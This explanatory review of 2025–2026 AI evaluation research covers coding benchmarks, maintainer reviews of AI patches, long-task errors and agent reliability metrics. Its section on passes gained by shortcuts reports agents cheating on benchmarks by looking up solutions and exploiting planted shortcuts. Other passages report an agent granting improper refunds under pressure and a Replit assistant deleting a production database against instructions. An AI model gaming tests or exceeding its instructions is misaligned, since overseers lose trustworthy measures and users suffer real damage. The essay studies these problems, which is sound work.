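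Sharma and Chopra wrote in the March 2026 version of their abstract that high coding scores "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". By May they had removed this claim from the abstract and described the benchmark as a test of how well problem-solving carries over to unfamiliar languages. The later description fits the results better, because a person who can solve a problem in Python without having memorised the solution may also fail to write a correct Brainfuck program from the manual alone.

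*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up in June, tested models on the same problems in four of the languages under more realistic conditions. The models could now edit files, run their programs as often as they liked, and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the problems in Brainfuck, where its best score had been 6.2%, and averaged 99.7% across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. In March, the best Brainfuck result listed on EsoLang-Bench's website for a system with such tools was 13.8%.

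The strongest models often avoided writing Brainfuck directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a Brainfuck program that adds two integers, its first handwritten attempt failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated code was about 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed all six tests. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse code, so it no longer had to keep track of every cell.

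When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude Opus 4.6 only 27. Even the best models did far better when they could work through a familiar language, which supports a more modest version of the original claim. But finding a way to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a useful form of reasoning, and the models did it without any suggestion in the prompt.

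Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own, and a written description of the strategy did not raise that number. It solved 64 when given a library of Python helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

These differences hardly appear in scores on the usual benchmarks. The six models in the follow-up scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than two models that scored well above it in the follow-up.

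### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also make a problem longer while keeping its rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better in 2025. Contamination could explain this, but so could other differences between the two contests, and puzzles gave the team more control.

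One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 disks take 255. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around 8 disks. Near this point they also began to reason for less time, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the standard algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise to more complex cases.

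The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen later described it as satire, in a post quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). It still identified a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted them as failures. The mistake does not explain all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

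Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the full list of moves was too long, and quoted one model as writing that it would do so. But at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 8 disks need only about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available, and the list would not exceed the limit until 13 disks. A model might still stop before reaching the limit, but that is a different explanation from running out of space.

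When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones. Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. The result shows that they knew the method, but not whether they could carry it out move by move.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini could move 100 pairs with a boat that held four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed.

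Much of the apparent collapse in River Crossing therefore came from a faulty test, while the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi was real. The models had a method but could not follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from memorising answers without understanding the problem. The models were also from early 2025 and could not run code. A model with a code tool could run the short program that the models Lawsen tested wrote, and get every move right.

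### The case for scepticism

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites the Apple results to support the much broader claim that machines can never match general human intelligence, and argues that high benchmark scores give little reason to think otherwise.

Their argument starts from the way models learn. Training reduces the average error on a set of examples,

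R = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A low average error is a reliable guide to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases that do not, because people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over many cases need not describe how any one case develops over time.

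They illustrate this with a repeated bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone eventually loses nearly everything. The average is therefore a bad predictor of any particular player's wealth.

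A benchmark is also a fixed sample, so on this view a perfect score shows only that a model can handle similar cases. The same objection applies to most altered questions. Once researchers publish a set of templates, developers can train a model on thousands of variations, so that questions with changed names are familiar to it too.

This is a good reason not to treat any single benchmark as proof of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed benchmark cannot show that an ability is absent either. Their theoretical argument has a similar limit, because a model that is not guaranteed to succeed on new kinds of cases may still succeed on many of them, and only testing can show whether it does. They predict that models will fail on fresh tests because models cannot cope with material absent from their training data.

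### Problems with no answer to memorise

Open mathematical problems are a direct test of that prediction, and AI had already solved some by the time Landgrebe and Smith published their essay in October 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, as one adds more points to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

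None of the usual explanations for a misleading score fits this result well. The model could not have memorised the disproof, because nobody had found one in 80 years. It did not benefit from a weak test suite either, because experts checked the argument itself. The model surely learned many of the ideas it used from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but it had to combine them into a long argument that was new and correct, which is reasoning by any ordinary standard.

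Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is the wrong place to test their main claim, which concerns complex systems such as people and societies rather than systems that explicit equations can describe. A proof about points in a plane does not show that a model can manage a company or handle a difficult conversation, but it does refute the idea that models can only repeat or slightly modify their training data.

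A new proof also shows what a model can do at its best, which may be very different from what it does on a typical attempt. Researchers can try many problems, run many attempts on each, and publish only the successes. *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini* (2026) also counts the problems that the system did not solve. According to Sharma and Chopra's summary, the researchers ran their system on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős's problems. The system settled 13, but 8 of those already had solutions in the literature. The other 5 solutions appeared to be new.

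Five new solutions in 700 is an impressive result for problems that professional mathematicians had left open, and it would be unfair to call it a 99% failure rate. But the successes alone would not have shown how many problems the system tried. The 8 rediscoveries also show that an "open" problem sometimes already has an answer that a model could have seen.

A mathematician can accept a thousand failed attempts for one correct proof, if someone can tell which one is correct. A company that uses a model to fix bugs usually wants the first attempt to work. It needs to know how often that will happen, and a single proof can't show this, however hard it was to find.

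## Does a passed test mean the job was done?

A company that asks a model to fix a bug wants a change it can safely add to its code. SWE-bench's grader checks only whether the change passes certain tests. A model can pass them honestly and still produce code the company would not want to keep. It can also pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding a published answer. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem by having programmers review a model's code as they would a colleague's.

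### What maintainers would accept

In open-source projects, experienced programmers called maintainers read each pull request and decide whether to merge it into the project's main code. For its March 2026 study, the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks from those three projects, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

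The maintainers applied their usual standards with two exceptions. They could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. They also ignored whether a patch included new tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. The second exception favoured the models, since a real project would often expect tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them. On average they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so much of the disagreement was probably about details. METR adjusts for these rejections by dividing each merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

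The models' merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their automated scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but produced mergeable patches on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%.

METR gives the adjusted gap a standard error of 2.7 points, calculated as if the 68% were exact. But the 68% comes from only 47 reviews and has its own standard error of about 7 points. The gap is still large if maintainers really accept 61% of such human fixes (about 20 points) or 75% (about 27 points).

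The maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's conventions. Some patches fixed the reported bug but damaged other parts of the project. The worst passed the tests but did not fix the bug properly.

The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches did not do the job. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests were faulty only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, which is real progress that test scores don't measure. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

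METR also compared how fast the two scores rose over time. The adjusted merge rate gained 9.6 points a year less than the automated score, which would mean the benchmark was becoming more misleading. The evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the trend lines are based on five models. When METR kept only the four models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the automated score.

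The size of the gap is much better established than its direction. METR also expressed the gap in terms of how long a task takes a human, using the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has a narrow range of task lengths, and METR had to extrapolate for some of the estimates.

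### One wrongly rejected fix in 27

METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, which seems to conflict with METR's result.

The two samples are very different. OpenAI audited tasks that its o3 model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects. OpenAI also asked whether the tests could reject a good solution, while METR asked whether they had actually done so, since a patch that fails an unfair test may have been bad anyway.

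Maintainers could also reject a failed patch for its style even if it worked, so METR's check probably misses some false fails. With only 27 tasks, the result is consistent with maintainers being willing to merge as many as 19% of all failed patches. Even at that rate, the adjusted gap would still be about 12 points, so faulty tests could account for part of the gap but probably not all of it.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The models also ran in a single harness, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

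### Code quality in newer models

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code. Only 70 of those studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. For instance, a technique for making code more secure might also make it harder to read, and most of the studies would not have detected this.

Kadam also ran new tests, some on thirteen current models. More capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but not more efficient. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. For example, a file-sharing site could pass every test of its ordinary features and still let users open other people's files by editing the web address.

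Kadam's results give some reason to doubt that better prompts would be enough. When the prompt asked for higher quality and the model had a single attempt, automatic code checkers reported more problems than before. Measures of the code's complexity and AI judges' ratings hardly changed. Generating several attempts and keeping the one a ranking program scored highest worked better. In a comparison of 66 techniques on one open model, only one beat this simple method by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.

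Another technique had the model revise its code until a checker reported fewer problems. The number of reported problems fell, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. Goodhart's law predicts this effect when a proxy for quality, such as the checker's count, is optimised. These results don't entirely rule out METR's suggestion, because a maintainer's comments on a particular patch are much more specific than a general request for good code.

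People who judge finished work still find the best models lacking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

Progress by this kind of measure has nevertheless been fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent had a success rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the increase may come from better harnesses,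 which the testers introduced along with the newer models.

### How much work is left after a pass?

A patch that a maintainer rejects may still save time if it needs only small repairs. METR estimated the size of these repairs in an earlier, much smaller study, its *Research Update* of August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. One task was to write a function that cuts text at the right places even when it contains emoji, each of which a computer may store as several characters. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average.

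Claude passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without changes. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the existing tests had missed.

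METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Across all 15 patches, the average was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and the 26-minute average is based on only four patches. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, so a small company might have accepted some of the patches.

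On these figures, even a failed attempt could save some time. But a developer must also write the prompt, wait for the model, read the patch and find out what is wrong with it. Measuring all of that requires timing people doing real work with and without AI.

### Trials with developers

METR ran such a trial in early 2025, and the linguistics blog Language Log reproduces the abstract in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

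The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them faster. The result surprised METR too, because the best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR later wrote that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

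The slowdown finding does not apply to current tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report a second METR trial that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is conclusive, because both intervals include no change.

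METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one.

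*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, fits this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Nobody knows how large the speed-up was on the tasks developers kept out of the trial.

Time is also an incomplete measure. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, varied with whether they had used AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

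In a later survey, which METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The first figure refers to the period in which the original trial found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results do not directly conflict, but they are a reason to be careful with self-reports. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

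METR's most recent attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task, so that they could not leave out work they would rather do with AI. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, and most software work has a much less clear-cut goal than reducing a program's running time.

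Companies' records suggest that some of the unfinished work passes to reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that had adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose with both AI assistants and agents, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A coding benchmark that ends when the tests pass does not measure this review and revision.

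### Passes gained by shortcuts

METR had to throw out several runs from its August 2025 study because the agent had found the original human fix online. This is an example of reward hacking, which in an evaluation means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task would not accept as doing it. A passing patch with poor documentation is at least an attempt at the task, but testers can learn almost nothing from a copied patch about whether the model could have written it.

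*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheat on Cybench, a benchmark of computer security puzzles. The team, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked each run for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disputes.

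The table shows the results. The "clean" column leaves out every pass in which the team found any sign of cheating.

| Instructions | Passed | Passed clean | Share of passes with cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Told to solve the puzzle legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Warned that cheating means failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

When cheating was not mentioned, 78 of the 210 passes involved it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two without cheating. Cheating also hid differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles, but GPT-5.5 passed 15 without cheating and Claude Opus 4.8 passed eight.

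The clean rate is a poor estimate of ability, however, because a model that cheats on a puzzle might have been able to solve it legitimately. When the team told the models to work legitimately, the average clean rate rose by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20, one more than its original total. The clean rates under the two stricter instructions suggest that cheating inflated the models' scores by perhaps 5 to 7 percentage points on average, rather than the 15 suggested by the first row.

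Results for single models are uncertain because each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction. The team estimates that a model's total could change by about four puzzles between runs by chance alone. The averages across all models are more reliable.

### Why earlier audits found so little

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in about 0.3% of run logs, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Another, called Meerkat, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

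Some of the difference comes from what the auditors counted. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts, while the other two are shares of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also defined cheating more broadly. They counted a search for a puzzle's solution as cheating even if nobody could confirm that the model had found and used the answer. Their 78 cheated passes may therefore include some real solutions by models that had searched without success.

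They also counted cheating in failed runs, which gives a separate rate of 33.0% of all attempts. Including failed runs cannot explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, since both figures cover only successful runs.

The test conditions differed too. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model tools for searching the web, and in the first condition they did not tell it to avoid published solutions. They suggest that other evaluations may already include instructions that discourage cheating. They also tested more models, including newer ones.

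It is debatable whether looking up a known solution counts as cheating when no stated rule forbids it. A security professional with a deadline would probably do the same. But people read a Cybench score as a measure of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses by itself, and a looked-up solution is not evidence of that ability, whether or not the model broke a rule.

### Rates on coding and research tasks

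Measured rates vary just as widely for coding agents. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, flagged 18 to 25% of Claude Opus models' passes on SWE-bench Pro as the result of a shortcut. METR reported in 2025 that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks, but in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. METR produced both of these figures, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the tasks.

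The reported rate of cheating also depends on the threshold for calling something cheating. *SWE-Marathon* used an AI judge to help rate all 1,300 runs on its very long programming tasks for suspicious behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first step that looks like a shortcut, and a score of 0.85 or more means that the submitted work deliberately gets around the grader. An auditor who counted every run above 0.3 would report a higher rate than one who counted only those above 0.85.

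In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by planting the shortcuts themselves. They gave seven agents small machine learning tasks in which a shortcut would raise the score on public test data but fail on hidden data. The difference between the two scores helped show whether an agent had taken the shortcut. Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. On the task scored by accuracy, those runs typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the public data, while the other runs typically scored half a point lower.

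Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

These figures do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a shortcut. An agent could have used a shortcut in good faith, assuming that new data would resemble the public data, but that cannot explain most of the cases. In the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method in their notes.

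A rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the fall, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. On Cybench, the strictest instructions cut attempts at cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks nobody can pass honestly, where stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. The difference may be that a ban on looking up a solution is easy to follow, while the shortcuts in BaitBench are choices about how to model the data. An agent whose stated goal is a higher public score has to recognise that the choice that raises the score is wrong.

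## Why can a model with high scores fail in long tasks?

A model that never cheats can still do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, because a long task has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the model completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

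The same arithmetic can make progress look smaller than it is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% per step doubles the length it can complete with the same chance, to 138 steps. On a benchmark of 500 single steps, that improvement would add two or three passes, which is about the size of the benchmark's standard error.

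The formula also helps explain Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 73% of the time, but the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, only 8% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any sudden loss of ability. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models had the right plan but made errors in carrying it out. Compounding errors don't explain why the models also reasoned for less time on the harder puzzles.

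### Mistakes that get repaired and mistakes that multiply

Real agents break both assumptions behind pⁿ. First, they can repair mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. If a model that errs on 1% of steps catches and fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unfixed error, and the task length it has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 346. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, although some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be repaired.

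Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total after those two words is 7.

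The team ran this on open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, which implies an average accuracy of roughly 95% per turn. Larger models kept going for longer, although the task required the same knowledge of every model.

The models also became less accurate as a run went on. The researchers checked only whether a model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. To find the cause, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Length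 alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but past errors still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the text it is working from contains its earlier ones. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

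Self-conditioning disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models in this mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task correctly instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. It may also have helped that the set-up removed their earlier reasoning and that they did not refer back to their old answers. Removing the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. The leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for the ordinary models of 2025.

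Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. The largest number of additions a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step were equally likely to fail, GPT-5 would be right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on 99.95%. No ordinary short benchmark could detect that difference, yet GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long.

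Adding numbers is much simpler than most long tasks. Each step has one correct result, the plan never changes, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People often need an agent to do the same kind of job many times. An agent that gets a refund request right on only one of five tries is of little use to a shop, because the customer sees only one try. The shop therefore needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, rather than a high pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

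Testers can estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, computing

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and averaging the result over all tasks. With five runs and k = 5, a task counts only if every run succeeds.

Two models with the same average success rate of 80% can have very different pass^k values. The table compares a model that has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task with one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

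| Metric | 80% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Once a company knew which tasks the second model fails, it could give those tasks to people. It couldn't do this with the first model, which might fail at any task on any day. But if the company has an inexpensive, reliable way to recognise a success, the first model is better because it will nearly always succeed within five tries.

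The metric pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service from the company Sierra. A language model plays a customer, and the agent under test talks to it, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the simulated company's rules. The grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

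Faulty tasks are especially damaging to this metric, since a task that wrongly fails a good agent even occasionally can spoil a whole series of attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, based on the records of 13 models' attempts. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own rules. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading.

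The models' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, so the faulty tasks had reduced the models' measured reliability by nearly half. The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

Some of the rise could come from the team starting its search for faults with tasks that nearly every model failed, since removing hard tasks raises a score even if those tasks are fair. But the researchers checked every suspected fault by hand, and they later learned that another team had found many of the same ones.

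The records also showed differences between models that were not visible in their pass^5 scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the rules did not allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A benchmark with few pushy customers would make the two models look interchangeable, though a real airline would soon notice the difference.

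### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found to be sound.

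Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed details such as date formats, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. Afterwards, it asked the models how confident they were in their work. It used all this data to compute twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | Little improvement; models chose similar actions but in varying order |
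| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but separated successes from failures no better on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

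The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of it because an average can hide a rare disaster. They mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An ordinary success rate would count that as one failure, the same as a typing error.

Over 24 months of releases, the reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and do not always use the same one.

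The slow rise is partly a result of how the team defined reliability. It wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy, so it scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. This gives 1 to a model that always succeeds and also to one that always fails. A model with a 10% chance on every task scores 0.64, and one with an 80% chance scores only 0.36. The second is obviously more useful, and its chance of five successes in a row has risen from one in 100,000 to one in three.

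The number of tasks that a model completes every time can therefore grow rapidly while its reliability score stays flat. Low consistency still means that current agents often fail at tasks they have shown they can do. Bad tasks do not fully explain the low consistency. Accuracy and predictability were clearly better on the sound airline tasks than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably higher.

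These results cover only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness could produce a different pattern. The team also set randomness to zero for models that allowed it, so those models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the test.

### How long a task can a model finish?

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person finishes in one hour, another in four hours, and a third gives up, the task counts as two hours long. Leaving out the failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

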